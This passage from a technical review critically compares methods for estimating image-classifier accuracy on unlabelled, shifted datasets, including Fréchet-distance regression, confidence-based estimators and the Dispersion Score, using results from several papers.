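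The same results weaken the case for the line, because every threshold they tried on photographs had a lower RMSE than the line, as did a threshold of 0.5 on digits. The second part of their objection is not entirely convincing either, because they could have chosen a threshold using the thousands of labelled sample sets they used to fit the line.

The photograph test also shows little about the network, because the three true accuracies all lie between 86 and 94 per cent. Predicting their average, 89.5 per cent, for all three datasets would give an RMSE of 3.00, slightly lower than the network's 3.04. Nobody could know that average without labels, but always predicting roughly 90 per cent would have done just as well. The network's result on the digit datasets is more impressive because the accuracies are much further apart, at 25 and 64 per cent, though there are only two datasets.

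### The Caltech case

The line's worst result on photographs was for Caltech, where it predicted 79.8 per cent and the true accuracy was 93.4. Deng and Zheng explain that a typical Caltech picture is easy to classify because it shows one prominent object on a simple background. COCO pictures are mostly cluttered scenes, so the Caltech features are far from the training features, and the resulting large FD gives a low predicted accuracy.

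Because the line slopes downwards, the predictions imply that Pascal had the smallest FD, followed by ImageNet and then Caltech. The true accuracies rise in the same order, from 86.1 to 88.8 to 93.4 per cent. Across these three real datasets, a larger FD therefore went with a higher accuracy, the opposite of the pattern in the 1,600 edited ones. With only three datasets, chance alone would produce this order one time in six. But no rule that predicts lower accuracy as FD rises, whether straight or curved, could have ranked them correctly.

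The Gaussian approximation is probably not the cause. FD can't exceed the squared W2 between the actual feature distributions, so the exact squared distance to Caltech is at least as large as the FD, apart from sampling error. Caltech resembles the row of the Gaussian example in which x₂ moved. In both cases, the features changed a lot without reducing the classifier's accuracy.

The network predicted 89.4 per cent for Caltech, which is still 4 points too low but much closer. Deng and Zheng attribute this partly to the mean and covariance, which carry more information about Caltech than FD alone. They also suggest that the meta-dataset may already contain sample sets with simple backgrounds, a large FD and a high accuracy. This is plausible, since a random patch of a photograph can be all sky or wall. The network could learn from such sets that accuracy can be high despite a large FD when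 the features have this mean and covariance. The line can't learn this, because FD is its only input. Deng and Zheng did not test the suggestion, for example by removing these sample sets and retraining the network.

Results for the other two classifiers complicate the explanation. The table shows the absolute errors that Deng and Zheng report, in percentage points, and the RMSE calculated from them.

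| Classifier | Regressor | Pascal | Caltech | ImageNet | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Line | 2.3 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Network | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | Line | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | Network | 0.6 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| VGG-16 | Line | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| VGG-16 | Network | 3.0 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 5.7 |

All three classifiers received the same Caltech photographs, which have simple backgrounds, but the line's error ranged from 4.4 to 13.6 points. So the size of the error depends on how each classifier represents those backgrounds in its features. The network's advantage over the line is large for ResNet-50 and smaller for DenseNet-121, but for VGG-16 the line is more accurate overall.

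### Errors under new edits

Deng and Zheng tested the regressors on changes that the meta-dataset did not include by editing the three real photograph collections. They covered part of the image with a grey square, slanted the image, evened out its range of brightness, or gave it a warmer or cooler tint. Two edited versions of each collection, plus the three originals, made nine test sets.

The network's average absolute error over the nine was 2.4 points, compared with 5.6 for the line. The paper says the network was more accurate on all nine, but by its figures this is true of only seven. The line was more accurate on one edited version of ImageNet, where it was off by 0.9 points and the network by 5.8, and on one version of Pascal, where the errors were 0.7 and 3.3.

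The line's prediction was too low in all nine cases, while the network's errors went in both directions. This suggests that, at the same FD, real photographs are systematically easier to classify than the sample sets. A likely reason is that an object pasted onto a patch of an unrelated picture is harder to recognise than one in its natural setting. A small test set can also inflate FD through sampling error, which would lower the line's predictions. The nine cases come from only three collections of photographs, so they are far from independent.

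### How the meta-dataset affects the result

Deng and Zheng varied the meta-dataset's range of edits, number of sample sets and number of images per set.

Deng and Zheng used ResNet-50 to compare four recipes for synthetic shifts: a new background alone, three edits alone, a new background with one edit, and the full recipe of a new background with three edits. Changing only the background gave large errors for both regressors, and three edits alone were also insufficient. As the recipe became more varied, the network regressor improved more than the linear one.

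The released code suggests that edits alone may not have been enough because they produced too few distinct shifts. There are only 20 ways to choose three edits from six. In the code for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, *Meta set* draws the strength of each edit separately for every image, so two large sample sets with the same three edits have nearly the same overall distribution. If the main experiments worked the same way, thousands of sample sets without new backgrounds would contain only about 20 distinct shifts, or somewhat more if the order of the edits matters.

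The number of sample sets matters a lot for the network but little for the line. Deng and Zheng found that the line did well with as few as 50 sets, which they attribute to it having only two parameters. The network did badly with so few and overtook the line only with many more. A comment in the code recommends more than 2,000.

Deng and Zheng found the same contrast when they fixed the number of sample sets at 1,000 and varied the number of images in each. The line's error hardly changed, but the network needed larger sets. They suggest that more images give more accurate means and covariances, which the network uses directly.

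These comparisons used the same three real photograph collections as the main results. Deng and Zheng's final recipe does well on those collections, but the comparisons cannot show whether it would be the best choice for others.

### Limits of the design

The biggest limitation is the small number of real test sets. The regressors were fitted to thousands of sample sets, but only five datasets, two for one task and three for the other, were used to test whether the fit carries over to real data. With so few, one dataset can greatly change the measured error. Without Caltech, the line's RMSE on photographs would fall from 8.6 to 4.3 points.

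The ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet before Deng and Zheng adapted it to COCO, so its features already suited images like those in the ImageNet test set. Simon4Yan traces the test images to the ImageCLEF dataset but does not state whether they were also among the pretraining images. Pretraining on ImageNet could make accuracy on this test set higher than expected from FD, which would help explain why the line's prediction was too low. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the line's predictions were also too low for Pascal and Caltech.

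Later studies kept the meta-dataset and changed other parts of the method. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) applies it to object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, and replaces FD with a measure of how stable the detector's boxes are. Its design is stronger in one respect, because its vehicle-detection experiment tests the regression on each of ten real datasets in turn. It makes 500 sample sets from the ten datasets, fits the regression on the 450 from nine of them, and tests it on real images from the tenth.

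Other papers replaced the distance or removed the need for a separate fit for each classifier. In *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021) trained a network to recognise objects and to predict how far each image had been rotated. Because the rotation applied to each image is known, accuracy on this second task can be measured without human labels. Across a series of datasets, rotation accuracy had a Pearson correlation above 0.88 with accuracy on the main task. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains one evaluator on many reference models so that it can adapt to a new model without labelled test data.

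### A retest on more datasets

Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test of FD in *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations*. The test is not fully independent, because Zheng was on the team. They compared FD alone with the combination of FD, mean and covariance on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and the 200-class TinyImageNet. They fitted the regressions on 700 or 800 edited sample sets per task.

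They also collected 25 new real test sets. Twenty came from searching the photo site Flickr for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, one set for each year from 2001 to 2020. The other five contained numbers cropped from pictures on the stock-photo site Shutterstock. The edited test sets used different edits from the sample sets. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points.

| Test sets | Kind | FD alone | FD, mean and covariance |
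|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (1 set) | Real | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Edited CIFAR-10.1 (30 sets) | Edited | 1.94 | 1.83 |
| Flickr (20 sets) | Real | 7.66 | 7.63 |
| SVHN (1 set) | Real | 0.85 | 2.09 |
| Edited SVHN (30 sets) | Edited | 3.30 | 3.04 |
| Shutterstock (5 sets) | Real | 11.91 | 11.79 |
| Edited TinyImageNet (75 sets) | Edited | 8.13 | 7.96 |

For CIFAR-10 and digits, the errors were about 2 to 3 points on edited test sets and about 8 to 12 points on the newly collected ones. Sun and colleagues think this is because the sample sets and the edited test sets are both artificial and resemble each other, even though the specific edits differ. But the error was small on CIFAR-10.1, a real test set whose makers tried to match the original CIFAR-10. It was also large on edited TinyImageNet, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the number of classes.

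Adding the mean and covariance made almost no difference here. It lowered the error by 0.03 points on Flickr and 0.12 on Shutterstock, and raised it on SVHN. In the original experiments, the network's error was less than half that of linear regression on both tasks. Sun and colleagues had fewer sample sets than the code recommends, which may explain the weaker result, though the original photograph experiment used only 1,000. The network's advantage in the original experiments may depend heavily on the particular datasets, especially Caltech and USPS.

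Sun and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian summary with a histogram of each feature's values, the centres of clusters in the data and a selection of extreme points. This more detailed summary reduced the error from 7.66 to 7.02 points on Flickr, from 11.91 to 9.52 on Shutterstock and from 8.13 to 5.95 on edited TinyImageNet, so reducing the features to a mean and covariance loses useful information. But most of the error remained, so the Gaussian approximation is unlikely to be the main problem on these datasets. The mismatch between edited sample sets and real test sets affects both versions.

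### Deng and Zheng's statement of scope

Deng and Zheng assume that the edits approximate real variation, and they describe two situations in which the method would fail. If the test set contains entirely different classes, the regression still returns an accuracy, which is "clearly incorrect". If the test set consists of ambiguous images, or of images altered to fool the classifier, true accuracy could be no better than chance, and no sample set resembles such a test set.

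They suggest adding such cases to the meta-dataset, or using a separate detector to reject test data that are too different from the training data. Adding cases helps only if someone anticipates them. A detector could also reject harmless data. Caltech was far from the training set, but the classifier did better on it than on the other two collections.

In slides for the same work, Deng and Zheng put the condition more simply, saying that the sample sets should cover the test sets and that there will be failures if they don't. Even coverage is not enough for the line to predict accuracy well. If Deng and Zheng are right that the meta-dataset already contained sets like Caltech, the line missed by almost 14 points on a test set that was covered. Checking whether a new test set's FD falls within the range of the sample sets is simple, but it cannot distinguish an easy dataset from a hard one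 at the same distance.

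## Tests on natural and adversarial shifts

Deng and Zheng had only five real test sets, too few to settle whether a line fitted on edited images also works on real ones. Guillory and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, with twelve networks and seven real image collections. The lines they fitted to FD predicted accuracy on new kinds of edit to within about 4 percentage points, but were off by about 11 points on natural shifts. The network's average confidence, a much simpler estimate, was more accurate on natural shifts. They concluded that FD and similar distances don't give reliable estimates under shift, although some results in their supplement fit that conclusion poorly.

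### Four groups of shifts

The twelve networks, all trained on ImageNet, were AlexNet, VGG-19, five ResNets of different depths, two larger relatives of ResNet, and three networks whose training included heavily altered images. Guillory and colleagues fitted a separate line for each network, predicting the accuracy gap from FD. They sorted the shifts into four groups:

- The first synthetic group has eleven edits: three kinds of noise, four changes of weather or light (frost, fog, snow and brightness), and four digital changes, such as JPEG compression and altered contrast.
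- The second synthetic group has eight edits: five kinds of blur, speckle noise, spatter and colour saturation.
- The natural group has six image sets. Three are versions of ImageNet-V2, a repeat of the original ImageNet collection by another team. The others are video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust), sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), and artworks and other renditions (ImageNet-Rendition).
- ImageNet-A stands alone. It consists of unedited photographs chosen because an ImageNet network got them wrong.

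The edits come from ImageNet-C, a standard set of image corruptions, and each has five strengths.

Fitting and testing use different groups, so the test shifts differ from the fitting shifts in kind, not only in strength. The separation isn't perfect, because speckle noise in the second group resembles the noise in the first. The natural group is also small. Three of its six sets are versions of ImageNet-V2, so the results for natural shifts rest on about four separate collections, regardless of the number of networks.

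Some of the real sets cover only part of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 30 and ImageNet-A has 200. For these sets, Guillory and colleagues computed the distance and the original accuracy from ImageNet images of the same classes only. Otherwise, the missing classes alone would have changed the features' mean and covariance.

### Average confidence and the difference of confidences

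A classifier gives every class a probability, and its confidence in an input is the largest of these. The average confidence (AC) on a dataset D is

AC(D) = (1/|D|) Σ maxₖ pₖ(x)

where the sum runs over the inputs x in D and pₖ(x) is the probability of class k. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80 per cent of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 80 per cent. For such a classifier, AC equals accuracy. Neural networks are often overconfident, and on the natural sets AC was mostly too high.

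The difference of confidences (DoC) between the base data B and the new data T is

DoC = AC(B) − AC(T)

The simplest way to use it involves no fitting:

predicted accuracy on T = accuracy on B − DoC

Suppose a network is 76 per cent accurate on the base data, and its average confidence is 81 per cent there and 65 per cent on the new data. AC predicts an accuracy of 65 per cent. DoC is 16 points, so the second method subtracts 16 from 76 and predicts 60 per cent. This method assumes that the network is as overconfident on the new data as on the old, which is a weaker assumption than perfect calibration.

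Guillory and colleagues also fitted a line from DoC to the accuracy gap, as they did for FD. DoC has an advantage over FD here because it is already in the same units as accuracy. Even without a fit, a 10-point drop in confidence suggests a drop in accuracy of roughly 10 points.

### Results after fitting on edited images

The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over the twelve networks. For methods that require fitting a line, Guillory and colleagues fitted it on the first synthetic group.

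| Method | Second synthetic group | Natural | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change in accuracy | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| AC, no line | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| DoC, no line | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| DoC, line | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |
| FD, line | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| Distance between means, line | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Discriminator (A-proxy), line | 5.2 | 33.5 | 110.9 |

(The main text puts the error of AC on natural shifts at 9.2 rather than 8.7.)

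On the held-out edits, FD and DoC were equally accurate, with about half the error of AC. On natural shifts, FD's error tripled, while DoC's rose by about one point. FD still had half the error of assuming that accuracy doesn't change, but AC was more accurate than FD and doesn't need a meta-dataset.

The choice of edits made little difference to this pattern. Lines fitted on the second synthetic group had errors of 12.6 points for FD and 6.6 for DoC on natural shifts. Replacing each line with a small neural network gave much the same ranking on natural shifts, so nonlinearity in the relation between FD and accuracy probably isn't the main problem. But a curve learned from edited images could still be wrong for natural shifts.

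The discriminator did worst. Like the H-divergence, it measures how well a second classifier can tell the two sets of features apart. It worked on held-out edits, but on natural shifts it was worse than assuming that accuracy doesn't change. Its average error on ImageNet-A exceeded 100 points, which is possible only because a fitted line can predict accuracies below 0 or above 100 per cent.

### Why pooling networks hides the relation

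The supplement plots each measure against the accuracy gap for all twelve networks together, and FD looks almost unrelated to the gap. Guillory and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because their regressions use one network at a time. When they plotted the same measures for ResNet-18 alone, the correlations were much higher.

The cause is the arbitrary scale of the features. Suppose one network loses 10, 20 and 30 points of accuracy at FDs of 10, 20 and 30. A second network loses the same amounts on the same datasets, but its features are ten times as large, so its FDs are 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. For each network, the correlation between FD and the loss of accuracy is 1. Across all six points it is only 0.36, because most of the variation in FD comes from the difference in feature scale between the networks.

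Confidence always lies between 0 and 1, so pooling hurts it much less. The discriminator's score also has a fixed range, and in the pooled plots for natural shifts only the confidence-based measures correlated more strongly with the gap, but it gave the worst predictions. The correlations come from lines fitted to the natural results themselves, while the predictions came from lines fitted to edited images.

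So the pooled plots are poor evidence about how well FD works for one network. They give good reason to doubt that a single line fits all networks, but the FD method doesn't use such a line.

### What the "MMD" result covers

Guillory and colleagues include maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) among their measures and name it, along with FD, as a distance that fails. MMD is a family of distances that compare the averages of chosen functions of the features. With suitable functions, it is zero only when two distributions are identical, so it can detect differences that a Gaussian leaves out.

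The formula in the supplement is much simpler:

MMD = ‖m_B − m_T‖

This is the ordinary distance between the two mean vectors, which equals the square root of the mean term in FD. It ignores covariance as well as shape, so two feature sets with equal means and opposite correlations, like those in the earlier two-feature example, would have an MMD of zero.

The measure therefore contains less information than FD, and its error of 10.4 points on natural shifts doesn't show that a distance sensitive to shape would also fail. Comparing it with FD shows roughly what the covariance adds to the mean. Adding the covariance reduced the error on held-out edits from 4.9 points to 3.8, but increased it on natural shifts from 10.4 to 11.3.

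The supplement's formula for FD adds the usual covariance term to an unsquared mean term. If the code did the same, the balance between the two terms differed from that in Deng and Zheng's experiments, which complicates this comparison. Either way, the experiment doesn't test the Gaussian approximation itself.

### Fitting on natural shifts instead

Guillory and colleagues also fitted lines on the six natural sets and tested them on edited images. They report the results in a supplementary table but don't discuss them in the main text. The errors below are in percentage points.

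| Fitted on | Tested on | FD | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First synthetic group | Second synthetic group | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Second synthetic group | First synthetic group | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| First synthetic group | Natural | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| Second synthetic group | Natural | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Natural | First synthetic group | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Natural | Second synthetic group | 4.5 | 9.6 |

FD beats DoC in the last two rows. Its lines were fitted without any edited images, but they were only about one point less accurate than lines fitted on the other synthetic group. DoC without a fitted line had errors of 5.8 and 4.3 points on the two synthetic groups, and fitting a line on natural shifts made these errors larger.

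This result is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that distances like FD carry no useful information about natural shifts. If FD were unrelated to accuracy across the six natural sets, a line fitted to them would have an arbitrary slope and would be unlikely to predict the effects of fog or blur. But the fitted slope was roughly right on average across all twelve networks.

The information could still be fairly coarse. Four of the natural sets are photographs or video frames, and the other two are sketches and artworks. A distance that only separated these two kinds might produce a sensible line, even if it couldn't rank the sets within each kind. The weaker claim, that a line fitted on edited images predicts accuracy poorly on natural ones, still holds. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, repeats the finding that standard distances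 are often ineffective under natural shift.

### ImageNet-A and selection by error

ImageNet-A is a much harder test. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), its makers downloaded labelled images from several online sources and kept those that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The images are called "adversarial" because of this selection, and their pixels are unaltered. In Guillory and colleagues' test, ResNet-50 lost 91.8 points of accuracy on ImageNet-A and the other networks lost between 74 and 89, so different networks tend to misclassify the same photographs.

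On ImageNet-A, the lines fitted to FD were off by 71.3 points. The true drop in accuracy averaged 86.5 points. The predictions were almost certainly all too high, in which case the lines predicted a drop of only about 15 points, as if the shift were mild.

Fitting on natural shifts reduced FD's error only slightly, from 71.3 to 69.1 points, and DoC's from 38.8 to 29.2. DoC did better because the networks were less confident about these images, but its error was still far too large for most purposes.

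The way the dataset was built explains much of the failure. If a network gives 1,000 photographs the same features and classifies 700 of them correctly, keeping only the 300 mistakes leaves the mean and covariance of the features unchanged. FD is therefore zero, but accuracy falls from 70 per cent to zero. The selection used the labels, so it caused concept shift in the feature space, which FD can't detect. DoC can't detect it either, because photographs with the same penultimate features receive the same confidence.

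Real misclassified photographs often show unusual viewpoints or backgrounds, so they differ somewhat from the rest in ways that FD and DoC could both detect. But ImageNet-A is a poor guide to how FD performs under ordinary covariate shift. It is more useful as evidence that a small FD can't rule out a collapse in accuracy. Researchers still use ImageNet-A as a hard test set, for example in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), which studies models that link images with text.

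### A misplaced line or missing information

Guillory and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the poor results on natural shifts. The distances may mainly capture information that matters for edited images. Or they may capture useful information about natural shifts too, but fitting on edited images gives the wrong rule for converting distance into accuracy. Better sample sets could correct that rule, but they can't help if two natural datasets have the same FD and very different accuracies.

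A line fitted on synthetic shifts can mispredict accuracy on natural ones when the network was trained on altered images. ResNet-50 lost 37 points of accuracy on the synthetic shifts and 25 on the natural ones. The network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, which alter the training images, lost 20 points on each. This training helped much more on synthetic shifts than on natural ones, so a given loss on synthetic shifts goes with a larger loss on natural ones than it does for ResNet-50. This was also the only network for which a line fitted to DoC did worse on natural shifts than plain AC. Guillory and colleagues suspect the reason is that the line was fitted on synthetic shifts.

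The results in the reverse direction, however, suggest that FD has a second problem. For FD, only the lines fitted on edited images did badly on the other group. If natural and synthetic shifts simply followed different lines, the lines fitted on natural shifts should have done badly too.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the accuracy gap on edited sets is exactly twice FD. Four natural sets have FDs of 5, 5, 20 and 20 and gaps of 0, 20, 30 and 50 points. The least-squares line through the natural sets is also gap = 2 × FD, so it predicts the edited sets perfectly. The line fitted to the edited sets is the same, but it misses every natural set by 10 points. The slope is correct for both groups, but the natural sets are more scattered around the line, and no straight line in FD can remove that scatter.

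The published errors are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. They are averages over twelve networks, and the two sets of lines could agree where the edited sets lie and diverge elsewhere. Guillory and colleagues didn't report FD's error for a line fitted on some natural sets and tested on others, which would be the most useful of the missing numbers.

### Later tests on natural shifts

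Miao, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation*, provide good evidence that the fitted line can be unstable. They used a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 edited sample sets supplied by a competition, then generated another 1,000 in the same way and fitted everything again. The test sets, which stayed the same, were CIFAR-10.1, artificially corrupted versions of it, and real images from Flickr. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points.

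| Predictor | Sample sets | CIFAR-10.1 | Flickr | Corrupted CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD | Supplied | 7.5 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| FD | Regenerated | 11.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Confidence | Supplied | 2.2 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
| Confidence | Regenerated | 1.6 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

FD predicted accuracy less well than confidence did on real images, as in Guillory and colleagues' experiment, but clearly better on corrupted images. Regenerating the sample sets raised FD's error on Flickr from 4.7 to 8.3 points but barely changed confidence's error. The classifier and the test images were the same both times, so the fitted line must have changed.

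A thousand points should determine a straight line quite precisely, so chance is an unlikely cause. The new sample sets probably differed systematically from the old ones, despite the shared recipe, but Miao and colleagues don't identify the difference. Someone following the published recipe could get either error.

Confidence doesn't always predict accuracy so much better than FD. In Sun and colleagues' 2021 retest on Flickr and Shutterstock images, the errors were 7.4 points for confidence and 7.7 for FD on Flickr, and 11.0 and 11.9 on Shutterstock. They used a different classifier, and converted each measure into an accuracy with a small neural network rather than a line. These differences may explain why confidence did so much worse on Flickr than in Miao and colleagues' test. Fitting on edited images can evidently fail for either measure.

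A larger collection of datasets can remove the mismatch between edited and real images. In *CIFAR-10-Warehouse*, Sun, Leng and colleagues (2023) gathered 180 datasets with the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They collected 143 by searching seven websites for photographs and cartoons in particular colours, and made the other 37 with an image generator. They predicted accuracy on each dataset using a line fitted to the other 179, so the line came from the same kind of data as the test set.

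Under these conditions FD and DoC were about equally accurate for a ResNet-44, with mean absolute errors of 7.36 and 7.35 points. Averaged over forty classifiers, DoC was slightly better, at 6.75 points against 7.35. DoC's advantage was much larger, about twofold, in Guillory and colleagues' test on natural shifts. The comparison is loose because the datasets and classifiers differ, but it suggests that much of FD's disadvantage in that test came from fitting on edited images. The present test is also easier than most real uses, because the 179 other datasets usually include some much like the test set, such as pictures from the same website in a different colour. Few people with a new unlabelled dataset will have such close matches.

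An error of 7 points is still large for a line fitted on such similar data. FD also ranked these datasets less reliably, with a Spearman correlation with accuracy of −0.81, compared with −0.93 on 188 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and its successors. FD therefore still carries some information about natural shifts, but refitting the line can't improve this correlation because it depends only on ranks.

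The errors vary with the kind of image. For the ResNet-44, FD and DoC had similar errors on searched photographs (5.9 and 5.8 points). FD had a smaller error than DoC on cartoons (9.2 points against 10.7) and a larger one on generated images (8.8 against 7.1). The largest difference was on generated images that imitate ordinary high-quality photographs, where FD's error over the forty classifiers was 12.6 points and DoC's was 7.0.

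These generated images may be another case like Caltech, where the images were far from the training data but easy to classify. Sun and colleagues note that the generated images often show large, distinct objects and are comparatively easy to recognise, though they observed this with classifiers trained on generated images. If this explanation is right, classifiers remain confident on these images, while their unfamiliar look raises the FD and so lowers the predicted accuracy.

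## Comparisons with estimators that use the classifier's outputs

Average confidence (AC) and DoC need only the class probabilities that a classifier gives each input. Between 2021 and 2024, researchers developed several more estimators that use the classifier's outputs. Three of the papers used FD as a baseline, and the new method outperformed it in all three. The design of the comparisons explains only part of FD's deficit. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 omit FD.

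### How the main rivals work

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), introduced by Garg and colleagues, predicts accuracy as the share of test inputs on which the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold using held-out labelled data from the training distribution, so that the share of those inputs above the threshold equals the classifier's accuracy on them.

The agreement method needs a second network, trained on the same data from a different random start. Its predicted error rate is the share of test inputs on which the two networks disagree.

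Energy uses the logits, the class scores that a classifier computes before converting them into probabilities. The energy of an input is −log Σ exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the logit of class k, so it is low when at least one logit is large. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 5 give the same confidence, 99.3 per cent, as logits of 2 and −3. Their energies differ, at about −10 for the first pair and −2 for the second.

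Confidence optimal transport (COT) uses the classifier's outputs rather than its features. It assigns each test input a label so that the labels occur in the same proportions as in the training data and the average penalty is as low as possible. The penalty for assigning label k to an input is 1 − pₖ, where pₖ is the classifier's probability for that class. The resulting average penalty is the predicted error rate.

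### Separation of the predicted classes

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, argue that accuracy depends more on how well the test features separate into classes than on how far they have moved. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted copies of that dataset. Two of the copies had almost the same FD (223.4 and 224.0), but accuracy was 61 per cent on one and 47 per cent on the other. Any smooth rule that uses only FD must be wrong by about 7 points on at least one of them.

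Their alternative, the Dispersion Score, takes three steps.

1. Group the test inputs by the class that the classifier predicts.
2. Compute the mean feature vector μⱼ of each group and the mean μ of the whole test set.
3. Compute S = log(Σ mⱼ‖μⱼ − μ‖² / (k − 1)), where mⱼ is the number of inputs in group j and k is the number of classes.

A fitted line then converts S into an error rate, as for FD. Computing S requires no training data, but the test set should be the same size as the sets used to fit the line, because doubling the number of inputs adds log 2 to S.

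The theoretical support is a bound on the lowest error that any classifier could reach on the test data. For two equally common classes, the bound is 0.5/(1 + Δ/4), where Δ measures the distance between the classes. It falls from 50 per cent when Δ is 0 to 10 per cent when Δ is 16. But it applies to the best possible classifier and the true classes, and a trained classifier whose boundary is in the wrong place can do much worse.

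The main experiment used three networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet) on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The table gives averages over the networks, ignoring sign. Projection norm retrains a network on the test inputs, with the classifier's predictions as labels, and measures how much the weights change.

| Method | CIFAR-10, R² | CIFAR-10, ρ | CIFAR-100, R² | CIFAR-100, ρ | TinyImageNet, R² | TinyImageNet, ρ |
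|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD | 0.874 | 0.970 | 0.864 | 0.976 | 0.847 | 0.976 |
| AC | 0.916 | 0.991 | 0.936 | 0.987 | 0.727 | 0.920 |
| ATC | 0.926 | 0.991 | 0.946 | 0.988 | 0.693 | 0.921 |
| Agreement | 0.785 | 0.967 | 0.927 | 0.982 | 0.599 | 0.878 |
| Projection norm | 0.947 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.984 |
| Dispersion Score | 0.972 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.987 |

FD had a lower R² than the Dispersion Score on all three datasets. FD still did clearly better than AC, ATC and agreement on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes.

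### How far the separation argument holds

The Dispersion Score can detect a change that FD misses. FD's Gaussian approximation uses only the overall mean and covariance of the features, so it can miss a fall in the variance between groups that is offset by a rise in the variance within them. Suppose a single feature has two equally common classes, centred at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1. In a second dataset the centres are −1 and 1 and each variance is 9. Both datasets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 10, so the FD between them is zero. But a classifier that splits the values at 0 is right 99.9 per cent of the time on the first dataset and 63 per cent on the second. The variance between the predicted classes falls from 9.0 to 6.4, so the Dispersion Score falls too.

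The published results exaggerate the difference between the two measures, though. The Dispersion Score leads FD by 0.10 to 0.12 in R² but by only 0.01 to 0.02 in rank correlation, which curvature does not affect, so much of FD's deficit in R² probably comes from a curved relation with accuracy. Xie and colleagues took the logarithm of their own score but not of FD, which is a squared distance. A square root or a logarithm might have made FD's relation with accuracy straighter, but it could not have separated the two test sets with an FD of about 224.

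Projection norm also fits the argument poorly, because Xie and colleagues classify it as a measure of distribution distance, yet its R² was higher than the Dispersion Score's on CIFAR-100 and about equal on TinyImageNet. The figures they quote to claim a clear advantage over it, such as 0.953 against 0.873 on CIFAR-10, come from a separate test with uneven class sizes. The Dispersion Score is clearly faster, though, taking about 11 seconds per test set on CIFAR-10 compared with 326 for projection norm.

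Classes separate well when their centres are far apart and each class is tightly packed, but Xie and colleagues also found that tightness had almost no relation to error. Their score worked less well when they replaced the predicted classes with clusters found in the features alone, and the difference grew with the number of classes. So some of the score's information comes from the classifier's decisions rather than from how the features are distributed.

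The clearest counterexample is adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to fool the classifier. With a line fitted on CIFAR-10-C, the Dispersion Score had the largest mean squared error of the five label-free methods, at 1.36, compared with 0.93 for AC. Grouping the images by their true labels reduced the error to 0.48. The attack had moved images into the wrong groups and pushed the groups further apart, so the features were well separated even though the predictions were wrong.

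On natural shifts, the Dispersion Score's advantage was larger. Xie and colleagues used PACS, Office-31 and Office-Home, three collections that each contain the same classes in several styles or settings, such as photographs and sketches. Averaged over the three networks, FD had an R² of 0.55, 0.07 and 0.60 on these collections, while the Dispersion Score had about 0.85 on each. But the number of data points was small. FD's rank correlations on Office-31 are consistent with six points, one for each ordered pair of its three settings. If so, each R² pools classifiers trained on different data, which can hide the relation between FD and accuracy, as in Guillory and colleagues' pooled plots.

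This evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one, namely that for ordinary corruptions, the positions of the predicted classes are usually more informative about accuracy than FD. Predictions can still be wrong when the predicted classes are well separated.

### Contrastive accuracy

Peng, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *CAME*, replaced the Fréchet distance with accuracy on a second task that needs no human labels. They trained a classifier both to recognise objects and to identify which altered images came from the same original. Using 400 edited datasets, they fitted a line to predict accuracy on the main task from accuracy on this matching task.

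On the five real datasets from Deng and Zheng's experiments, the errors ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, while FD's reached almost 14 on USPS and Caltech. On corrupted TinyImageNet, the error was 2.5 points, compared with 8.1 for FD.

These comparisons are not like for like, because Peng, Duan and colleagues took FD's figures from earlier papers, which used other classifiers. Their own digit classifier was 88.6 per cent accurate on USPS, while Deng and Zheng's was 64.1 per cent accurate. The test data also differed in at least one case. Sun and colleagues found the 1.94-point error listed for FD on CIFAR-10-C using 30 edited versions of CIFAR-10.1.

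The comparison is another case in which the measure with the stronger correlation had larger errors. On the edited COCO photographs, FD had a slightly stronger Pearson correlation with accuracy than the matching task (0.908 against 0.898). But on the three real photograph collections, FD's errors averaged 7.2 points, against 0.8 for the matching task.

### Energy

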